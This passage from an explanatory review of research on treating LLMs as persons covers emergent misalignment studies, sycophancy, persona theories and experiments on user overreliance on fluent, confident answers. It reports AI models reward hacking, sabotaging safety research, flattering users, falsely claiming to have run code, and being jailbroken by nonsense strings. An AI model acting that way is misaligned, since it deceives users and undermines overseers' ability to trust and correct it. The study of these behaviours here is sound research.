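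The persona account explains the result by the kind of person who would secretly put security holes in a stranger's code. That person is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and would give other hostile answers as well. The account also predicts that the hostility will disappear if the user requests insecure code for a good reason, and Betley and colleagues found this when the requests gave a reason such as teaching. Anthropic reports a similar result with Claude. Training it to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but explicitly asking it to cheat during training prevented the sabotage and hostility.

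A harmless version of the effect is harder to explain as damage to safety training. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, stating, for example, that the United States had 38 states.

### Rival explanations of the hostility

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose that harm spreads from the training examples to prompts that the model represents in a similar way. Before fine-tuning six open models, they recorded the models' internal activity on the training examples and on 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully, and measured how far each prompt lay from the average training example. An LLM judge then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harm.

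Answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training examples. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Misaligned answers also fell by about half on average when the researchers changed only the format, rewriting medical advice as code or code as advice.

Li and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned models with models they had told to be evil. On a wider set of prompts, the correlation averaged −0.75 for four models fine-tuned on insecure code and −0.08 for the same models with the evil instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning does not produce a general evil persona. But the −0.08 is an average of very different results, ranging from −0.66 for one model to +0.69 for another. They also averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, and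 both choices make the relationship look stronger.

Li and colleagues' results count against a character who is equally evil everywhere. Marks and colleagues don't propose such a character, since in their theory the text of a conversation can also change which character appears. Still, Li and colleagues can predict where the harm will be greatest, which the persona theory can't do on its own. But distance is less helpful for explaining why a model that learned to write bad code starts to recommend enslaving humans.

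Nadaf tested for a persona more directly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read identical replies twice, with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless the first time and cautious the second. The difference in internal activity gave him a pattern that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. When he removed this pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

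This is good evidence that fine-tuning can draw on something the model already represents. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be why that behaviour did not spread. Another of Nadaf's results goes against the theory. Models he trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code with an educational purpose. The study covers one fairly small model and has a single author.

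Fine-tuning may also damage the network's ability to portray any character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so part of the increase came from fine-tuning itself. Costa and Vicente offer this explanation as a complement to the view that fine-tuning changes the Assistant's character.

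One might expect a malicious character to recognise itself as malicious. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad answers. They asked each resulting model 350 questions, repeating each question ten times. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled.

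| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

The models trained on code, legal advice and security advice always identified with the aligned AI, even though they gave harmful answers. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own harmful replies beside an alternative, it picked its own as the more typical only 14% of the time. A hypocrite might behave like this, but the persona theory doesn't predict which training data will produce a hypocrite. Weckauff and colleagues note that it doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

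The effects of narrow training may spread for a simpler reason, which is that a broad change in persona is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues showing this. Researchers can't yet rank the explanations with much confidence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that each rests on different models, training data and methods. At present the persona theory is better at predicting what kind of behaviour will spread than how far it will spread or how the model will describe itself.

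### Sycophancy and flattery

Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. If a user writes "I think the answer is 12, can you check?", an assistant may confirm 12 even though it would have answered differently if asked only the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to produce steps that led to it.

People may flatter to get a promotion, avoid an argument or be kind, and they usually have a private opinion that differs from what they say. A likely cause of an LLM's agreement is preference tuning. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the model will learn to agree, and will keep doing so with users who have no way to reward it.

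An assistant's sycophancy may still draw on what the model learned from human flattery. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that found internal features that were active on text where people behaved sycophantically. Strengthening those features made the assistant sycophantic too. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports weaker evidence of the same link. When a small model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, read advice written by people, replies labelled "Enabler" moved its internal activity towards directions associated with sycophancy and optimism. The paper describes these signals as exploratory.

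Thinking of an assistant as a flatterer therefore helps a user predict when it will agree, but is less helpful for preventing that agreement. A person who flatters out of fear may become honest if promised that criticism is safe. For an LLM, the promise is only more text in the context window, and its effect could vary between models. The user can instead ask again in a new conversation without giving their opinion, so that the assistant has no stated view to agree with. If the answers differ, neither is necessarily what the model "really thinks", so the user still needs to check which is correct.

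The persona theory also implies that training an assistant out of unpleasant behaviour could sometimes backfire. Marks and colleagues warn that if training rewards an assistant for replying eagerly to abusive users, the network may learn to simulate someone who is hiding frustration, and that this character may then deceive people in other ways. They infer this from the theory and have not tested it. Their warning also does not imply that all warmth is deceptive, whatever effect warmth has on users' trust.

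### Behaviour unlike any person's

Marks and colleagues list several behaviours that seem to count against their theory. Some models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being good at mathematics, or have given bizarre answers to altered versions of famous riddles. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, replied that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Researchers have also found meaningless strings of characters that make models comply with harmful requests, although the strings would not persuade any sensible person.

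One explanation for failures that seem unlike a person's is that the network sometimes portrays the assistant character badly. If someone in a novel claims that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. In both cases, the novelist is still writing a character. The sentence would serve a different purpose only if, for example, its digits carried a coded message.

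This defence works well for the error in counting the letters in "strawberry", because tokens explain it independently of any persona. The explanation offered for Haiku's contradiction is only a guess, that the network combined a habit of answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions with the character's knowledge. If defenders of the theory could dismiss every odd behaviour as a bad portrayal, no behaviour could count against it. The theory is easier to test if we use it only to predict what the assistant will attempt, and use tokens, context length and other properties of the network to predict whether it will succeed.

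Sometimes the model stops playing the assistant character altogether. When asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times, assistants have started producing text resembling pre-training data. A bored person would stop or complain, but would not start reciting a web page.

### Is there anything besides the character?

Even a complete description of the Assistant might not predict everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. People who hold this view often picture the network as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in the simulation.

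Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might select which character appears. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads the user even though Bob really doesn't know, so someone looking for signs of a dishonest character would find none.

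One experiment suggests that post-training affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude had to continue the message rather than reply to it. It gave an 88% probability to the coin landing on the side that led to the probability problem, and 1% to the other side. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant would prefer, while the version without post-training usually gave about even odds.

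This is evidence against the idea that a finished assistant is still a neutral simulator. But it doesn't show that the network has goals of its own, because the Assistant's preferences may carry over into other text. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the request as though it were part of a programmer's file. Marks and colleagues see few signs of coherent goals in such output, which is evidence against the strong view that the Assistant is a mask over a network with its own goals.

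How well treating an assistant as a person predicts its behaviour may change as post-training grows. Networks that learn chess or Go entirely by reinforcement learning can play to win without imitating human characters, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a persona. Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that their theory remained as useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They are unsure whether this will last.

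### Attributing too much and denying too much

Treating o3's story about the MacBook as a deliberate lie would be anthropomorphism, because it attributes an intention without enough evidence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that people who try to avoid anthropomorphism can make the opposite mistake and overlook real abilities, because they judge LLMs by human standards without justifying those standards. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares this mistake with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial" in the study of animals.

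One form of the bias is assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two. The second method often gives better results because it doesn't require the model to make an explicit judgment about grammar. A model that fails the first test may therefore still be sensitive to grammar.

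Unequal test conditions can produce the same mistake. In one comparison, people did better than LLMs on complicated sentences with nested clauses, but the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the task. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The other form of the bias is to deny that a model has an ability because it uses a method that people don't. Claude's two routes for adding 36 and 59 are a good test case. A method that works on new numbers amounts to an ability to add, even if people don't use it, whereas a table of memorised sums does not, because it would fail on new numbers. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 is a reason to distrust its explanation, but is little evidence about whether it can add.

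Comparisons can also be unfair because they exaggerate what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the tendency to expect near-perfect scores from a model while excusing human errors as slips. People made many mistakes on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems, for instance, so a model could match them without a perfect score.

Excuses for a model's failures need limits too, because if a researcher can blame every failure on the test's format, no result can disprove the claim that the model has the ability. Millière and Rathkopf recommend varying the conditions and examining the model's internal mechanisms to find out whether the proposed obstacle caused the failure. They add that researchers can also read human concepts into those mechanisms, since a pattern they find inside a network may contribute little to its output. An ability that appears only under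 ideal conditions is also of little use to someone who relies on the model under ordinary ones.

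## Why fluent language is taken as a sign of competence

Few users test an LLM before they rely on it. They read what it writes, and it nearly always writes well. A person who writes well about a subject usually knows something about it, so a reader may assume the same of an LLM.

### Four properties of an answer

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and gets the answer, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." Each answer in the table differs from that sentence in one property.

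| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| Less fluent | "Capital from Australia, Sydney it is." |
| Less plausible | "The capital of Australia is Toronto." |
| Less confident | "The capital of Australia might be Sydney." |
| More human-like | "My dad taught me that the capital of Australia is Sydney." |

None of these answers gives the real capital, which is Canberra. Readers who don't know that will probably reject only Toronto.

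Fluency depends on wording, so anyone who knows English can judge it. Plausibility depends on what the reader knows. For example, the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital sounds right to many Europeans but not to Australians. Expressed confidence is how sure the writer sounds, which may differ from any confidence researchers measure inside a model. Human-likeness is how much the answer reads as if a person wrote it.

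A text can score high on some of these properties and low on others. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) rated documents for empirical plausibility, on a scale from scientifically impossible to already true, and separately for coherence and expert-sounding style. Nearly all the documents got top marks for coherence and style, so those ratings did little to distinguish them.

### The argument in four steps

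The claim that fluent language misleads people about LLMs rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Among people, good language about a subject is evidence of ability in it.
2. Readers apply the same cue to LLMs.
3. In LLMs, good language is weaker evidence of ability.
4. Readers therefore misjudge what LLMs can do.

The conclusion also depends on readers not allowing for the difference between people and LLMs. In an invented example, 80% of people who know an answer write about it well, and so do 20% of people who don't. If half of all people know the answer, good writing raises the chance that the writer knows it from 50% to 80%. The LLM in this example also knows half the answers, but it writes well 99% of the time when it knows the answer and 95% of the time when it doesn't. Its good writing raises the chance that it knows the answer only from 50% to 51%. A reader who judges the LLM's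 writing like a person's will be 29 percentage points too confident that it knows the answer.

If the LLM answers 90% of questions correctly, the same reader's confidence in an answer will rise from 90% to 97% when it should stay at about 90%. The mistake therefore matters less as models improve, even if their prose remains an equally poor guide to whether they are right.

### What wording reveals about people

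In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the first premise. They asked 100 people to describe pictures on subjects such as basketball and classic rock, then gave them 30 quiz questions on each subject. Another 160 people read descriptions by two of these writers and chose the one they thought would do better on the quiz. They chose correctly 65% of the time after reading one description from each writer and 74% of the time after reading 12. The second figure is close to the best anyone could do, since even someone who knew each writer's results on half of the questions would predict the winner on the other half only 79% of the time.

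The useful cue was specific detail, such as the name of the person in a photograph. Writers who got more than 90% of the quiz right gave about three times as many specific details per description as those who got less than 50% right, but they did not reliably write more words. The study didn't measure grammar or style, so it supports the first premise more for detailed language than for polished language. Bower and colleagues also cite work in which people could use word length, which is closer to polish, to tell doctors' advice from lay people's.

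Details help less when the reader can't check them. One writer described a photograph as "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park". The man was King, but Michael Crichton wrote *Jurassic Park*. The researchers' equations show how much such a mistake should have mattered and how much it did:

| One more detail from a writer | Effect on the odds that the writer knew more | Effect on the odds that a judge with a quiz score of 50% chose the writer | The same for a judge with a quiz score of 90% |
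|---|---|---|---|
| True | +25% | +38% | +38% |
| False | −4% | +15% | about 0 |

Judges who knew little about a subject gave credit for false details, and even those who knew a lot barely penalised them. This did little harm because only about 14% of the details were false. An LLM's fabrications can be just as specific. The dissertation DeepSeek-R1 invented had a title, a university and a year, the kind of details that impressed the less knowledgeable judges.

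The Association for Psychological Science column on metacognition cites this study when it warns that people may struggle to spot an LLM's errors outside their own field. The inference is reasonable, but the study included only human writers.

### Easy reading and a confident tone

Psychologists have also studied whether people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to read. Ease of reading differs from fluency, since good prose can be hard to read in faint print. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow print on a white background. People judged the yellow statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the black ones true more often, whether or not the statements were true.

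People are more likely to believe a statement after it has been repeated. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* gives the usual explanation. People learn from experience that true statements tend to be easier to process, and they then treat that ease as a sign of truth even when it has another cause, such as repetition.

There is much stronger evidence that repetition makes a statement more believable than that clear print does. According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, experiments that vary visual contrast have had mixed results. If the effect matters for LLMs, repetition is probably the more important cause, because a model that tends to produce common text will often repeat claims the reader has seen before. But these experiments don't test whether good grammar makes a statement more believable or the writer seem more competent.

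*The Trajectory of Truth* suggests that people can also correct for the effect when it is obvious why a statement feels easy to process. A reader who keeps in mind that an LLM writes well about everything might likewise give its style less weight.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) reviews research on how a confident tone affects whether people believe a witness. In a mock trial, jurors found more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. In a later experiment, people believed a highly confident eyewitness to an accident more than a cautious one, and learned only with experience to discount confidence that didn't match accuracy. A user can learn to discount an LLM's confidence in this way only by finding out which of its confident answers were wrong.

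### ELIZA and its users

The best-known evidence that people apply such cues to machines is 60 years old. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could hold a typed conversation. It worked by rearranging the user's own words:

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords from a list and picks the one with the highest rank. In "It seems that you hate me", suppose this is "you".
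2. A rule for that keyword splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. Another rule discards the first part and puts the third into a stock phrase, giving "What makes you think I hate you".
4. If the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark that would fit almost anything, or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

ELIZA's most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without appearing ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient or user, as does any knowledge or insight they credit to the therapist or program.

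He also reported that it was very hard to convince some people that ELIZA was not human. His secretary, who had watched him build it, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote that short exposures to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* adds that users' sense of intimacy persisted even after he explained how the program worked.

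These stories are weak evidence for the second premise. Weizenbaum didn't say how many people reacted this way. His secretary's request for privacy doesn't show that she thought the program understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reports that archive versions of his famous sample conversation differ from the published one, which suggests that someone tidied up the published one. ELIZA also rarely stated facts, so its users may have felt understood without trusting it to know anything.

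*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that people constantly interpret what they see and hear, and that seeing intelligence in a program like ELIZA is a normal result of this habit rather than a delusion. It also describes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum praised a simple program for the board game gomoku for creating "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". That program produced no language, so a machine can seem intelligent without fluent language.

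Weizenbaum proposed an experiment, which he never ran, to test how much ELIZA's language mattered. He would gradually make its replies worse and record when people stopped finding it credible.

Later writers named this tendency the ELIZA effect. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) applies the idea to ChatGPT and argues that the plain meaning of its replies encourages users to misunderstand how it works. o3's claim to have run code on its own MacBook Pro would be an example. The claim itself presents o3 as someone using a computer, while ELIZA's users had to imagine a mind behind its questions.

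### Formal and functional competence

The third premise is that good language is weaker evidence of ability in an LLM than in a person. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) supports this by dividing the ability to use language into two parts.

Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. An English speaker knows to use "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", although the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. They also know that "a beautiful five days in New York" is correct, although "a days" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world. It requires reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

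Brain research suggests that language and thinking are separate in people. The brain areas that respond to language do not respond when people do arithmetic or logic. Some people with severe aphasia after a stroke have almost no language but can still play chess. People with semantic dementia can still speak but lose basic knowledge, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. In most people, though, good language and good thinking go together, so fluency can still be evidence of competence.

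Mahowald and colleagues judged the formal competence of LLMs in English to be close to human and their functional competence to be patchy. A model trained on about as much language as a child hears scored 86% on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, compared with 89% for people. But models could write "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Models also recognised the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble working out from it that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be better too.

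Models also learn the two kinds of competence at different speeds. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed an open model, OLMo 2, through its training. The model passed 80% on BLiMP's grammar tests within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to do reliably better than chance on false-belief tasks. These tasks require working out what someone mistakenly believes, such as where they think an object is when another person has moved it in their absence. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used a model's internal activity to predict activity in people's brains. A difference in how well this worked for the left and right hemispheres appeared just as the model started to write well-formed prose, and did not track its progress in maths or common sense.

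However, the gap between a model's grammar and its functional abilities may end up small. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the largest of six small Pythia models scored 82.4% on grammar and 75.7% on a mixture of functional tests.

### Does the distinction still hold?

Many of the failures that Mahowald and colleagues listed are now out of date. For example, they described GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic on large numbers, whereas GPT-5.2 did better than people on Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday reasoning problems. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) accepts that LLMs often do better than people on cognitive tasks, but argues that they process even grammar differently. LLMs' formal competence is also imperfect. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models' judgments about grammar differ from people's.

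This progress contradicts the popular view that LLMs can write but can't reason. It is consistent with Mahowald and colleagues, who wrote that functional competence was not out of reach for models trained on language. They expected it to require specialised training or outside tools, and current assistants have both.

The third premise doesn't depend on that view, because it requires only that good prose be a weaker sign of ability in an LLM than in a person. To show how early the prose stopped improving, Mahowald and colleagues compared how several models completed the sentence "The meaning of life is". GPT-2, from 2019, was already grammatical. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both wrote sentences that a person could have written, and a reader could not have learned from them that GPT-4 was better at arithmetic.

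Prose is also little help in telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. When an LLM never declines a question, the fact that it answered is no evidence that it is right. That fact becomes weak evidence when the model sometimes declines, as GPT-4o did when it was allowed to skip questions.

A fluent answer from a 2026 model is more likely to be right than one from a 2019 model, mostly because the newer model is more capable, not because it writes better. Whether readers misjudge the answer depends on what they expected. Someone who remembers the chatbots of 2019 may underestimate a current model, while someone who has seen it answer a hard question correctly may expect too much of it. Only experiments on what people believe and do can show which mistake is more common.

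### Epistemia

In their December 2025 paper, Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. Users can easily skip comparing sources when an LLM gives them one finished answer instead of the several documents a search engine would return.

They trace the problem to seven differences between human and machine judgment:

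| Difference | People, in their account | LLMs, in their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from what they perceive and from social life | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make sense of a situation | Split text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, intuitions and learned concepts | Use statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
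| Causality | Reason about causes and about what might have happened | Depend on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can withhold judgment | Cannot notice doubt and must answer |
| Values | Have a stake in their judgments | Predict text with nothing at stake |

The first two rows describe text-only models fairly well. The row on metacognition is too absolute, because GPT-4o tended to decline the questions it was least confident about. Its token probabilities were also a good but imperfect guide to which of its answers were right, which counts against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones.

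Their paper describes an LLM's answer as a random walk over a network of tokens, with each step following learned probabilities. This is a fair account of how the model draws tokens, but it leaves out the computation that sets the probabilities. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, that computation included an intermediate step, Texas.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues insist that Epistemia persists even when every answer is correct. This makes their claim hard to test, because no improvement in accuracy could count against it. Epistemia also seems to apply to much of ordinary life. Someone who follows a pharmacist's correct advice about how many tablets to take hasn't evaluated the evidence either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would probably reply that the pharmacist has evaluated it and is accountable for the advice. In that case,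 the deciding factor is whether anyone has checked the answer, which depends on more than the model.

### A person with institutions against a bare text generator

In *Beyond Epistemia* (July 2026), Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about plausible answers but object to the comparison behind it. It compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a text generator stripped of the search tools, instructions, users and organisations that surround it in practice. Some of the contrast therefore comes from including the person's context but leaving out the model's.

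They add that it flatters people, who also mistake correlations for causes, misjudge their own confidence and fail to withhold judgment. Science is reliable largely because written records, replication and criticism catch such errors. Good evidence supports this objection. When people answered Cash and colleagues' trivia questions, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

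Cabitza and Colombo propose to judge the whole process, from the prompt to whoever is responsible for the result. They compare two doctors who use the same model. One asks it a question in an ordinary chat. The other uses a system that:

- retrieves passages from an official clinical guideline,
- displays them separately from the model's summary,
- shows where sources conflict,
- requires the doctor to check and sign each claim before it enters the patient's record.

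Cabitza and Colombo blame part of the problem on products designed to present a plausible draft as a finished answer. A different interface could present the same text as provisional, with its sources attached. This wouldn't make the model any more like a person, but it would give a doctor a much better chance of catching a mistake.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call search tools and outside sources only partial remedies. They warn that these additions can make an answer more persuasive without making anyone responsible for it. References could help a doctor catch errors, but a tired doctor might sign every claim because the page is full of them. Their paper has no data on which is more common. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in systems with and without references and counting how many reach the patient's record.

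The objection is also weaker for someone who is alone at home and asks a chatbot about a rash. No guideline or colleague checks the answer before the person makes a decision, so the comparison with a bare text generator is more accurate. Only the person can check it, and they may know as little about rashes as Bower and colleagues' least knowledgeable judges knew about *Jurassic Park*.

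## What experiments show about trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude that a system will perform well, and reliance is acting on its output. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may distrust the answer and follow it anyway because nobody else is available. Surveys can measure how much people trust a model, but to find out whether that trust does harm, researchers have to look separately at what people do with right answers and with wrong ones.

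### Following right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Reliance is appropriate when a person follows right answers and rejects wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, and its developers then make the same answers sound more persuasive. Each cell of this invented example gives the number for the plain answers first and the number for the persuasive ones second.

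| | Person follows the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance: 42, then 48 | Underuse: 18, then 12 |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance: 16, then 32 | Appropriate rejection: 24, then 8 |

The person follows 58 plain answers and 80 persuasive ones, so a survey would probably show higher trust. But correct decisions fall from 66 (42 + 24) to 56 (48 + 8).

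The same change in behaviour could be harmless if the model were more accurate. If the model is right with probability *a*, persuasive wording improves decisions when *a* times the rise in following right answers exceeds (1 − *a*) times the rise in following wrong ones. In the example, people follow right answers 10 percentage points more often and wrong ones 40 points more often, so the wording helps if the model is right more than 80% of the time. Several of the experiments on real users set the model's accuracy at about 50%, so they show well how people react to errors but exaggerate how often people would meet them.

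### What readers think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. The study appeared in a journal in January 2025 but tested older models, using multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 and trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They then showed 301 people in the United States the questions and the models' explanations, without those probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each person judged 40 answers.

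The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the readers' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured both with the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Answers correct | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
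| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities contained a useful warning, and hardly any of it reached the reader through the prose.

The calibration gap compares the model and its readers on a different measure, expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence and find the difference between average confidence and the share correct in each band. They then average these differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 45 of them (75%) are. The reader gives another 40 answers a 50% chance, and 16 (40%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.13.

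Readers' errors were larger than the models' in all three cases. For GPT-3.5, readers' errors were about 0.29, whether or not they thought they knew the subject well. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the readers' error came from believing the model too often.

Part of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked ones on which the models' confidence varied widely, which left the models right only about half the time on the exam questions, so a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have seemed too trusting. The discrimination gap is firmer evidence, because lowering every estimate by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged.

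### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write replies of three lengths, each stating that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and the expression of confidence.

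Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was surer or its explanation was longer. The data were 25 times more probable if explanation length affected readers' confidence than if it did not, which is fairly strong evidence of an effect but doesn't measure its size. The extra words did not help readers spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, where 0.5 is chance. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of the model's real confidence, so readers could not use it to judge whether an answer was right.

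To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, such as "not sure" for an answer with a low internal probability. Among these ratings, both gaps were narrower than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to pay more attention to its statements of uncertainty, or they might stop reading them.

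Even with matched wording, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Suppose a model is 40% sure of option B and 20% sure of each of the other three. A reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose B. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the person can do something else, such as look it up, which the experiment did not offer.

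### Confident wording in four languages

For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. After each question, they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

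| Language | Relied on confident wording | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

GPT-4o expressed doubt more often in Japanese than in English, but Japanese speakers still relied on replies more in Japanese than in English. This was true however confident the reply sounded, including when it began with a hedge. Hedges are common in Japanese conversation, so readers may take them as politeness. English warnings translated word for word into Japanese would probably have a weaker effect.

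The last column is the researchers' estimate, not an observed rate, of how often people would rely on a confident wrong answer. The error rates come from translated exam questions, and the reliance rates come from geography questions whose answers the participants never saw.

It is also unclear whether these people relied too much. GPT-4o's confident answers in English were right 89% of the time, and people relied on confident wording only 66% of the time. That is too little reliance if looking up the answer takes five minutes and a mistake does no harm, but it may be too much if someone will use the answer to decide where to send a parcel of medicine.

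### Confident wording in flawed reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tone affects how carefully people read a model's reasoning. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, judged whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable and gave its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put one kind of error into the rest. They also changed the tone by swapping words, such as "perhaps" for "definitely". Each of 800 people saw one example, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

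| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording barely changed trust or agreement but made people less likely to report an error, an effect that a survey of trust alone would have missed. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with confident wording than with neutral wording.

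The result may mean that confident wording made people less likely to report errors in general, rather than worse at finding them. The percentages appear to include the intact reasoning, because their average of 46% is close to the average for all four versions of the reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed ones (58%). Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. But Park and colleagues found the largest effect on reasoning that left out a step, which suggests that some real errors went unreported.

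### Explanations and sources

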